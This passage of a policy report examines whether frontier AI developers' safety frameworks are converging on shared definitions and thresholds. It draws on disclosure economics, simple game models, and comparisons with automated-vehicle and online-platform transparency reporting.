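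| Amazon: automated AI R&D | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models | None stated | Appropriate safeguards |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ask whether AI could replace researchers and how much it speeds them up, but they set different limits. Anthropic illustrates its rule about a doubling in the pace of progress with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At twice that pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, and because the gains multiply, the total would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

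If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, they could all describe the situation accurately and still reach different verdicts. Anthropic's threshold would be met if automating research was a plausible cause. The speed test in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would not be met, because it requires a fivefold increase sustained for several months. Whether Google DeepMind's threshold was met would depend on what the company considers substantial.

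Companies might not be judging the same thing when they report whether they have met a threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share-sale filing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Someone who compared Anthropic's "met" with a rival's "not met" could therefore be comparing a forecast about one company with a test of another company's model.

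### Closer in some revisions, further apart in others

Revisions have brought Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks closer on biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed its main category to biological and chemical threats and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of research topics (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Anthropic's thresholds still covered all four that May, but its 2026 versions cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also used to define its higher threshold by the help a model could give to a state weapons programme. The definition now refers to a well-funded team that lacks top specialists, which is closer to the expert in OpenAI's definition.

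Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research match only in part. In 2025 Anthropic had a lower threshold for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. It now has a single threshold, made up of a replacement test and a speed test, which resembles OpenAI's "Critical", but it no longer has an equivalent of OpenAI's "High". Anthropic has also changed the baseline for measuring acceleration. Version 3.0 of its framework used the progress of 2018 to 2024, but it was unclear whether doubling that progress meant faster gains in what AI can do or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specified faster gains in what AI can do, and by version 3.4 Anthropic had removed the fixed years.

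OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, preferring to handle it through product usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, and said its approach was still exploratory. In this case, a legal requirement influenced OpenAI more visibly than Google DeepMind's example did.

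The companies have also changed the number of levels in opposite directions. OpenAI cut its levels from four to two in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a new kind, called tracked capability levels, in version 3.1 of its framework. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

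In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI turned towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. Anthropic built version 3.0 of its framework around the need for "a strong argument" at each threshold, because it could no longer specify in advance which tests would be decisive. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it is working on a framework to codify them. The shared term is an improvement, but two arguments are harder to compare than two test scores. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

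Convergence can also weaken companies' commitments. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it follows some of these recommendations only if it is confident that competitors do too. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but readers can no longer tell from the policy alone what Anthropic will do, because that also depends on its rivals.

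### Good practices that few companies copied

If companies were systematically learning from each other's frameworks, the best parts of each should have spread. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, provide a way to check this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For every score, the researchers give their reasons and the quotations they relied on.

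Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure how closely each framework matches an ideal that SaferAI staff helped design, so low scores alone don't mean the frameworks are bad for such a young field. They also don't directly measure how similar the frameworks are, since two companies could each earn 18% for entirely different practices.

The study calculates a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these leading practices would score 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic. Every company therefore lacks good practices that a competitor has already published.

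| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risk | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest because it takes no new science. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named person in charge of carrying it out. Two years later, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median company scored zero, though competitors had had two years to read about the role. Some may have preferred committees, and the study measures only what companies wrote down. Still, the gap suggests that publishing a practice is not enough to spread it.

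Many of the commitments are also too vague to copy accurately. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clear justification.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the shared vocabulary using a different method. Their Oxford-led study, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, chiefly ISO 31000 on managing risk and its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. They found that the frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but often differ in terms, processes and how companies carry them out. SaferAI staff also worked on this study, so the two studies' findings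 are not fully independent.

In the standards, risk combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers usually set a threshold by what a model can do, without explaining why they chose that level or how it translates into severity and likelihood. Without that link, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's "High" in biology represents as much risk as its "High" in cybersecurity, let alone as much as Microsoft's.

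Companies mostly developed their own vocabulary even though an agreed one already existed. They had some reason to, because the standards are abstract and their writers did not have frontier AI in mind. ISO also reviews the standards only every five years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies facing that kind of uncertainty to look to each other before looking to a standards committee.

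### Where the shared headings came from

METR's 2023 proposal is a more likely source than the Seoul commitments for the headings that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share, because all three companies published their frameworks before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published only four days before it and may well have seen drafts of the commitments, but the other two published months earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that it draws on METR's proposal, along with "industry best practices". METR's *Published company policies* notes that METR has continued to offer developers its help. This looks more like shared professional advice than companies copying their rivals.

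The Seoul commitments probably explain much of what came afterwards. Companies that had promised governments a framework by a fixed date produced one, and the commitments already listed thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping. But the commitments let signatories define a threshold by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways. Six of the nine later companies chose abilities, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done. Because the choice was theirs, the six were more likely following the earlier companies' example than responding to pressure, although they could have learned of that example through METR.

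Companies acknowledge in general terms that they influence one another. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wanted to offer a framework from which others "might draw inspiration". Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that the wider discussion of such frameworks informed its approach. Neither statement identifies a definition that one company took from another.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic published a heavily revised policy two months later, but it attributed the changes to its own first year of experience, and both companies had frameworks long before Schulman moved. Shared origins may explain why the two companies think about danger in similar ways, but they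 are weak evidence of where any particular threshold came from.

The best evidence of direct copying is in Microsoft's framework. OpenAI's first version, published in December 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. In biology, a model reached the top level if it could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's framework of February 2025 uses the same four names, and its top level includes helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". A match this specific is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the Seoul commitments contain nothing like it. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so its staff may have learned the scheme from OpenAI's staff rather than from the published document. Two months after Microsoft adopted the four levels, OpenAI reduced its own to two.

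## Why a company may prefer its own definitions

Microsoft borrowed OpenAI's risk levels, but most developers have kept their own definitions, even after years of access to their rivals'. This is partly because of scientific uncertainty. A company may also benefit from using terms nobody else uses, because they make it harder for readers to compare it with its competitors. According to a well-known argument in economics, competition should stop companies from doing this.

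### How competition could force disclosure

Two American economists published versions of the argument in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a closed box of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box, and the buyer knows only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller may label the box vaguely but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a blank label to mean that the box is empty. The seller therefore can't do better than to write the true number.

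Suppose three AI developers sell to hospitals. A hospital would pay 90 for a system with high safety, 60 for medium and 30 for low. It knows there is one of each but not which is which, so it offers each silent developer the average value of the silent developers' systems.

| Developers still silent | Price offered to a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low | 60 | High, which gets 90 |
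| Medium and low | 45 | Medium, which gets 60 |
| Low | 30 | Nobody |

The low-safety developer gets 30 whether it discloses or not, and hospitals end up knowing the quality of all three developers. Economists call this unravelling. It could help spread common tests, because once a few good performers had published scores on a test, customers would suspect any developer that hadn't.

Grossman's result holds only for claims that buyers can check. Buyers can count apples, but they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody knows what "best" means. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, the first of which is that products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality. AI safety has many dimensions, and developers define most of them for themselves.

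Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products differ on several dimensions and customers want different things, a company with a high-quality product may choose not to reveal its quality, even if doing so costs nothing. Dranove and Jin explain that better information can make customers more willing to switch sellers, and the resulting price competition can hurt both good and bad sellers.

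### When each company writes its own test

Suppose each of the three developers can choose its own safety test. The high-safety developer chooses a hard one, the low-safety developer chooses an easy one, and all three truthfully report that they passed. Hospitals that can't tell the tests apart will pay 60 for any of the systems. Compared with full disclosure, the low-safety developer gains 30 and the high-safety developer loses 30.

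The high-safety developer could explain why its test is harder, but the low-safety developer can write an equally long explanation, and hospital staff would need enough expertise to judge between them. Grossman deliberately set this problem aside, remarking that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a research record.

Readers' limited attention makes the problem worse. In the main model of *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman discloses everything relevant because the buyer can detect any withholding. But if the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. Two developers could therefore run identical tests and publish very different reports. If both ran the same ten tests and each highlighted its best three results, the average overlap between the two lists, by the measure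 described earlier, would be only about 0.20, assuming their strengths are unrelated.

A rule against lying doesn't guarantee clear reports, and there is some experimental evidence that people exploit readers' limits. In the laboratory study *Complex Disclosure*, participants had to report private information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make their reports. They chose complex reports more than half the time, which benefited them because readers made systematic mistakes. The experiment did not involve AI companies, and a 200-page system card may be long because its subject needs that much explanation.

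Buyers also have less reason to suspect a silent developer when tests can be inconclusive, a situation that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are safe and worth 90 each to a buyer, while the other 50 are unsafe and worth 30 each. One test in five is inconclusive. Forty safe developers publish good results, and the other ten stay silent along with the 50 unsafe ones. The silent developers are worth 40 on average, so an unsafe developer earns 10 more than it would if buyers knew the truth. A developer can hide more easily if it also decides what counts as "inconclusive".

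### A game with two definitions

Whether companies converge also depends on how they respond to each other. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, must each choose a definition of dangerous biological ability for their next reports. Alder currently uses definition A, and Birch uses definition B. Both benefit if they choose the same one, for instance because customers find their reports more useful, but each wants the shared definition to be its own so that it can avoid rewriting its tests. In the table, Alder's payoff comes first.

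| | Birch uses A | Birch uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder uses A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Alder uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are stable, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. If the companies have settled on A, for example, Birch gets 2 and would get only 1 by going back to B. If each has kept its own definition, either could gain by adopting the other's. The companies should therefore converge, and would disagree only about whose definition to use. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes a similar choice in industries where products are more valuable if they work together. Companies can fight to establish a standard or compete within a shared one, and they don't always prefer the same kind of competition.

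The outcome changes if companies fear comparison, as participants in the HAIP framework did when they objected to ranking. Suppose that matching definitions makes the reports comparable, and that comparability costs each company an amount c in lost customers or embarrassment. With c at 1.2, the payoffs become:

| | Birch uses A | Birch uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder uses A | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| Alder uses B | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.8 |

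Agreeing on either definition is no longer stable, because Birch does better by returning to B if they agree on A, and Alder does better by returning to A if they agree on B. If each company commits to one definition instead of choosing at random, the only stable outcome when c is between 1 and 2 is for each to keep its own. When c is above 2, swapping definitions would also be stable, but that would be absurd and their reports still wouldn't be comparable.

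A company may want to avoid comparison even if it has nothing to hide. In *Price Competition under Limited Comparability*, Piccione and Spiegler (2011) modelled two sellers of identical products who each choose a price and a way of presenting it. Customers who can't compare the two presentations stay with their current seller. If customers could always compare, the sellers would undercut each other until neither made a profit. But if, for example, some prices are in dollars and others in pounds, and customers can't convert them, both sellers can make a profit. Piccione and Spiegler also found that narrow rules meant to make comparison easier can leave a market less competitive, because sellers adjust their prices and presentation in response.

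### What the game leaves out

The numbers are invented, and c probably differs between companies. Suppose that only Birch fears being ranked, so c is 1.2 for Birch and zero for Alder, which expects to do well. Agreement on A would give Birch 0.8, so Birch would leave. Agreement on B would give Alder 2 and Birch 1.8, and neither would want to change. The only stable outcome is for both companies to use Birch's definition. A common definition may therefore suit the more reluctant company, and agreement alone does not show that the definition is rigorous.

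Companies also report repeatedly and on several subjects, so they can trade concessions. Alder and Birch could both use Alder's definition in biology and Birch's in cybersecurity. With c at 1.2 for both, each would get 1.8 on one subject and 0.8 on the other, for a total of 2.6, compared with 2 if both kept their own definitions. A company that broke the deal would gain 0.2 in the first year compared with the deal, but if its rival then did the same, it would lose 0.6 in every later year. Companies that expect to keep reporting could therefore agree on a package of definitions even when neither would accept the other's definition on a single subject alone.

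Pressure from customers or investors would help too. If they penalised both companies for reports that didn't match, a penalty of just over 0.2 would be enough to make either match stable when c is 1.2. The required penalty grows with the fear of comparison, and whether readers can impose it depends on their power over the company.

The game's most doubtful assumption may be that a shared definition makes reports comparable. Two companies can adopt the same words but keep different tests, which gives them many of the benefits of agreement with little risk of being ranked against each other. The frontier safety frameworks fit this pattern, since they use the same headings but different thresholds. But the thresholds may differ because developers don't yet know how to measure the risks they agree on, rather than because they want to avoid comparison.

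### What large companies choose to say

Researchers have examined which AI risks companies are willing to name, though nobody has measured how much AI developers fear comparison. The survey by Saeri and colleagues covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, mostly in early 2026, and checked them for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model made the initial classifications, and people reviewed all of them.

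Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk, and neither did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (plus or minus about eight percentage points). So many companies would probably not stay silent if customers and investors treated silence as a bad sign. Saeri and colleagues suggest that disclosing AI risks earns companies little credit and may attract criticism. When a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it manages its risks well or not at all.

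Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values. A reader could therefore compare what two developers say about discrimination in 55 of the 78 possible pairs, but what they say about misalignment in only one.

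Fear of comparison is only one possible reason for the gap. Discrimination has been a legal concept for decades, so companies have lawyers who know what to say about it. Misalignment is a newer idea, and a company that raises it may seem to be admitting that it could lose control of its product. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts expected a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it.

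The survey measured whether companies name a risk, which they must do before they can agree on how to define it. It also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because their shares were not publicly traded, so the 15% figure does not cover all frontier AI developers.

### What companies published about their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

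The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and a thief could use them to run a copy.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The commitments also didn't suit every signatory, since some largely did not develop models and had few weights of their own to protect.

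The researchers had to write their own criteria because the commitments were often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them. Before the study, each company could decide what it had promised, much as the low-safety developer could choose its own test. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. Companies would then have less freedom to choose flattering definitions, but fewer might be willing to sign.

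### Secrets, lawsuits and different products

Some information is dangerous to publish or valuable to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds evidence of a dangerous ability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare defences. But advanced projects find such evidence more often, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research.

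Suppose that a developer gains 3.5 from issuing a warning and loses anything from 0 to 10 by preparing it, with every loss equally likely. The rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and when it does, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. An advanced developer therefore expects to lose 1.5 from the rival's response and will warn only if the loss from preparation is less than 2, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced developer expects to lose 0.5 and will warn 30% of the time. The developers furthest ahead are therefore the most likely to stay silent in Ding's model, whereas silence in the apple example meant that the seller had little to offer.

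Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Ding's model concerns whether to warn at all, but similar reasoning could apply to definitions. A company that reports its score on a private scale reveals less than it would with a common test, which would show a rival exactly how far behind it is.

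However, a company can keep a result secret and still publish the definition behind it. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that a company can acknowledge that security flaws in its AI are a concern without describing its defences. They favour giving sensitive details to regulators in confidence, alongside public reports, but most large companies have few channels for doing so. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a recipe or a security plan, but a weaker reason to use different terms from everyone else.

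Legal liability could push companies towards their own definitions or towards shared ones. A precise claim is easier to prove false in court than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a definition that the company is certain to meet, or no firm promise at all. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the policy researcher Lisa Soder criticised developers for using phrases such as "we may decide" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). But if something goes wrong, a company may find it easier to defend a definition that the whole industry uses than one it invented.

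Companies' safety frameworks may also differ because their products differ. At the same summit, Cohere's Sara Hooker said that its framework focused on privacy, security, data and the effects of working in many languages, while other companies' frameworks were about "more sci fi, long-term risks". This emphasis suits Cohere's business customers, even if it also leaves out risks on which the company might compare badly. Cohere could share a vocabulary with OpenAI without running every test that OpenAI runs. Where both companies test for data leaks, for example, they could define a leak the same way.

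### Companies that gain from comparison

Some companies argue that they benefit from being open. Salesforce was among the first to file a HAIP report, and its chief ethics officer makes this argument in Goldman (2026), *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She calls a common framework and language critical, and complains that different legal definitions of risk create "compliance headaches". But those are differences between countries' rules, and a company can want governments to agree on definitions while still preferring its own to a competitor's.

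In the game, companies have another reason to move early. When the cost of comparison, c, is below 1, a company that publishes first and sticks to its definition can expect its rival to follow. If c is 0.5, for example, Alder would get 2.5 and Birch 1.5. This advantage disappears if the rival is so afraid of being ranked that it would rather not match. Moving early also carries a later risk. According to research that Dranove and Jin review, a company with a good score this year may hesitate to publish it because people will expect another next year, when the result may be worse.

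Comparison is probably most valuable to good companies that customers don't yet know. Dranove and Jin recount the common view that strong reviews in the American magazine Consumer Reports were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. The magazine judged every company's cars itself, so the Japanese carmakers did not need General Motors to adopt their definition of a reliable car.

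## When each company chooses what to count: automated vehicles and online platforms

Developers began testing self-driving cars on US roads in the 2010s. Consumer Reports could not buy and test these cars as it could every company's conventional cars, so outsiders had to rely largely on what the developers published. Social media companies likewise began to report how they dealt with terrorist material on their services. In both sectors, companies reported on the same subjects but mostly decided for themselves what to count, much as AI developers do now. Both sectors have several more years of reports than AI does.

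### Twelve headings and no metrics

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, published voluntary guidance on automated driving. It listed 12 safety elements, including how a car detects objects, what happens when its system fails and how developers protect it from hackers. Developers could publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment explaining how they handled each element, in any layout and wording. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), one purpose was to encourage the industry to set its own safety norms. Bogen and colleagues make a very similar claim for AI reporting.

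Companies shared headings from the start because NHTSA had written them, but few companies discussed measurement. Uber did in its November 2018 assessment. Of the five companies that had published earlier, only Ford mentioned it, and only once, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). Even the headings varied slightly, since BMW covered all 12 but added its own words to some, as the center noted in *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*.

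Uber published its assessment less than eight months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan at the time. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test.

When the NTSB reported on the crash in 2019, 16 developers had submitted self-assessments, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB said the assessments varied considerably in topics and detail because they were voluntary, the guidance was cursory and NHTSA did not evaluate them. An NTSB investigator described some as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

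The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments from anyone testing on public roads, and that it evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. This caution was defensible, since compulsory reporting could have locked in poor measures. But NHTSA left the assessments unchanged while it waited for the agreement they were meant to encourage.

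By late 2024, 27 of the 59 companies that NHTSA identified in the field had published an assessment or at least a web page, but NHTSA knew of none that had updated its full assessment. This is a serious problem for the convergence claim, because a company that reports only once can't revise its definitions after reading other companies' reports. Newcomers could still have copied earlier reports, but some of those have disappeared. NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists nine companies, including Uber, whose links the agency removed because they no longer worked.

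Pennsylvania got more information from companies through a voluntary system. The state did not require a permit for testing, but all six developers testing there applied for one. Officials told the NTSB that companies valued the state's stamp of approval. Developers could submit their federal self-assessment as part of the application, but none of the six received a permit until it had supplied more documents or explanations. Companies may therefore voluntarily disclose more when someone reads their reports, asks questions and offers something in return. The NTSB's account does not show whether the six companies also came to use the same measures.

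### What counts as a disengagement

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the self-driving system was disengaged. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the system when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take over. The second condition depends on judgment, since a driver who takes over near a school may have prevented a crash or may only have been careful.

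Suppose three companies have identical cars, and each drives them 100,000 miles. In each fleet, drivers switch off the automated system 100 times: 20 after a fault, 30 as a precaution and 50 for routine reasons, such as the end of a shift.

| What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Faults only | 20 | 5,000 |
| Faults and precautions | 50 | 2,000 |
| Every deactivation | 100 | 1,000 |

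The first company's cars appear five times as reliable as the third's, though they are the same cars.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses that found large differences in companies' reporting practices and in the conditions in which they tested. The companies' reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also left out simulations and testing on private roads or outside California. The DMV did not require these reports for driving under deployment permits, which allow public use, so a company's most mature service could be missing from its figures.

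The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced this system describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The regulation's own definition was narrower, so it is not surprising that companies also differed in what they counted. The department concluded that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. A test driver's takeover now counts only when it responds to a fault that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. Companies enter the data in a fixed template, and an accompanying dictionary specifies the field names, formats and units. The industry had lobbied for a measure more closely tied to safety. The new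 measure is clearer, but it leaves out precautionary takeovers, some of which may have prevented crashes, and companies still have to judge why a driver took over. For more than a decade, California law had given companies a shared term but no shared way of measuring it, and the 2026 template is the state's first serious attempt to provide both.

### How the levels of driving automation spread

The sector's most successful shared vocabulary came from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. One of its committees published the first version of J3016 in January 2014. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2 the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the system drives by itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals.

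A standards body wrote these definitions, and regulators then made them hard to avoid. NHTSA used the levels in its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, less than three years after the standard appeared. Its index of self-assessments covers levels 3 to 5, and California's 2026 rules take several definitions from the same standard, including the new one for system failures. The self-assessments may have helped spread the levels, but they can't have created them, because NHTSA did not invite companies to publish any until 2017.

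The levels describe who must watch the road and who must be ready to take over, not how safely the car drives. They may have spread so easily partly because a company can call its car level 4 without disclosing a crash rate.

Companies have still applied the levels incorrectly. NHTSA notes on its crash-data page that some reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems, a term reserved for level 3 and above, and that others made the opposite mistake. So even in the most favourable case, companies had not fully agreed on terms years after the government adopted the definitions.

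### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, NHTSA began requiring named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or level 2 driver assistance, under its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), but it did not require self-assessments. A 2025 revision kept the basic structure but eased some requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the data collection for three years, with modifications. The US government was also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

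A crash is easier to recognise than a justified takeover, so crash counts are a better basis for comparison than disengagement counts. But crash counts are not adjusted for distance. If company A reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles and company B reports 40 in 8 million, B has four times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at 5 per million miles against A's 10. Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive, because there are fewer chances to crash in a quiet suburb than in a city centre.

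Lin and colleagues add that companies differ in how much they can find out about their own crashes. A company whose cars send back more data may therefore report more crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a comparison with human drivers based on 7.14 million driverless miles. Lin and colleagues consider such studies stronger evidence than raw crash counts. But a company often has the best access to its own mileage data, and it has an interest in the result.

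Self-assessments could have helped fill this gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, suggested that NHTSA have companies explain in their self-assessments how they would make crash and mileage data public. NHTSA replied that changing the 2017 guidance was outside the scope of the renewal it was seeking.

The industry has also tried to agree on metrics itself. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommended a set in AVSC (2021), mainly to help manufacturers decide whether a fleet was ready for the road. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) still found no metric or set of metrics that the whole field accepted. It compared 33 metrics, in up to 51 variants, for just one situation, in which one vehicle follows another.

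Since 2021, federal law has thus produced a partly shared metric, the number of reportable crashes. The sector has not converged on evaluation methods. California's new rules require companies seeking to test without a driver to describe their safety case, but the state's DMV acknowledges that no overarching safety standard exists and lets each company choose its methods.

### More reports on extremist content, in different terms

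The OECD has repeatedly checked how the world's 50 most popular content-sharing services report on terrorist and violent extremist content. In 2020 it found that five of them published reports specifically on the subject. According to the OECD's *Current approaches to terrorist and violent extremist content*, these five defined terrorism and violent extremism differently, measured different things in different ways and published on different timetables.

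These differences can greatly change the reported numbers. Suppose ten accounts each post the same propaganda video 100 times, and a service removes the posts and the accounts. It could truthfully report one video, ten accounts or 1,000 posts. Another service might report nothing because it does not classify the group behind the video as terrorist.

The number of services with such reports rose to 11 in 2021, and the original five had added information. But in the second edition of *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online*, the OECD found that services still used different metrics and definitions. By the 2022 edition the number was 15, and the OECD still found it difficult to judge how well the industry's measures were working. In the fourth edition, which covers 2023, the number was 17, and the OECD still called for more consistency.

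In 2022 the OECD also launched a voluntary reporting framework with a common questionnaire about such content. According to the benchmarking, the number of services reporting rose by only two the following year, the slowest growth since the series began, which does not suggest that the framework drew in many new companies. That number includes reports in any format, so services that already reported could have adopted the questionnaire without raising it.

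The OECD also looked at the 50 services that spread the most extremist content, many of them smaller, and voluntary reporting was rare among them. Only six published reports in 2023, down from eight a year earlier.

The number of popular services that issued reports more than tripled over three years, yet the OECD's editions document no convergence across the group on terms, metrics or methods. Some pairs of companies may have moved closer together, but the overall result is strong evidence against the idea that companies will settle on common definitions once enough of them publish.

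### What the EU's common templates changed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content, but this legal duty alone did not make their reports comparable. The European Commission acknowledges that early reports varied widely in format and categories. It therefore introduced compulsory, machine-readable templates. The largest platforms first had to use them for reports covering the second half of 2025, which they published in February 2026.

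*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the new reports from eight large platforms. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, so the paper can compare each company's two accounts of the same activity. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

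| Platform | EU database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
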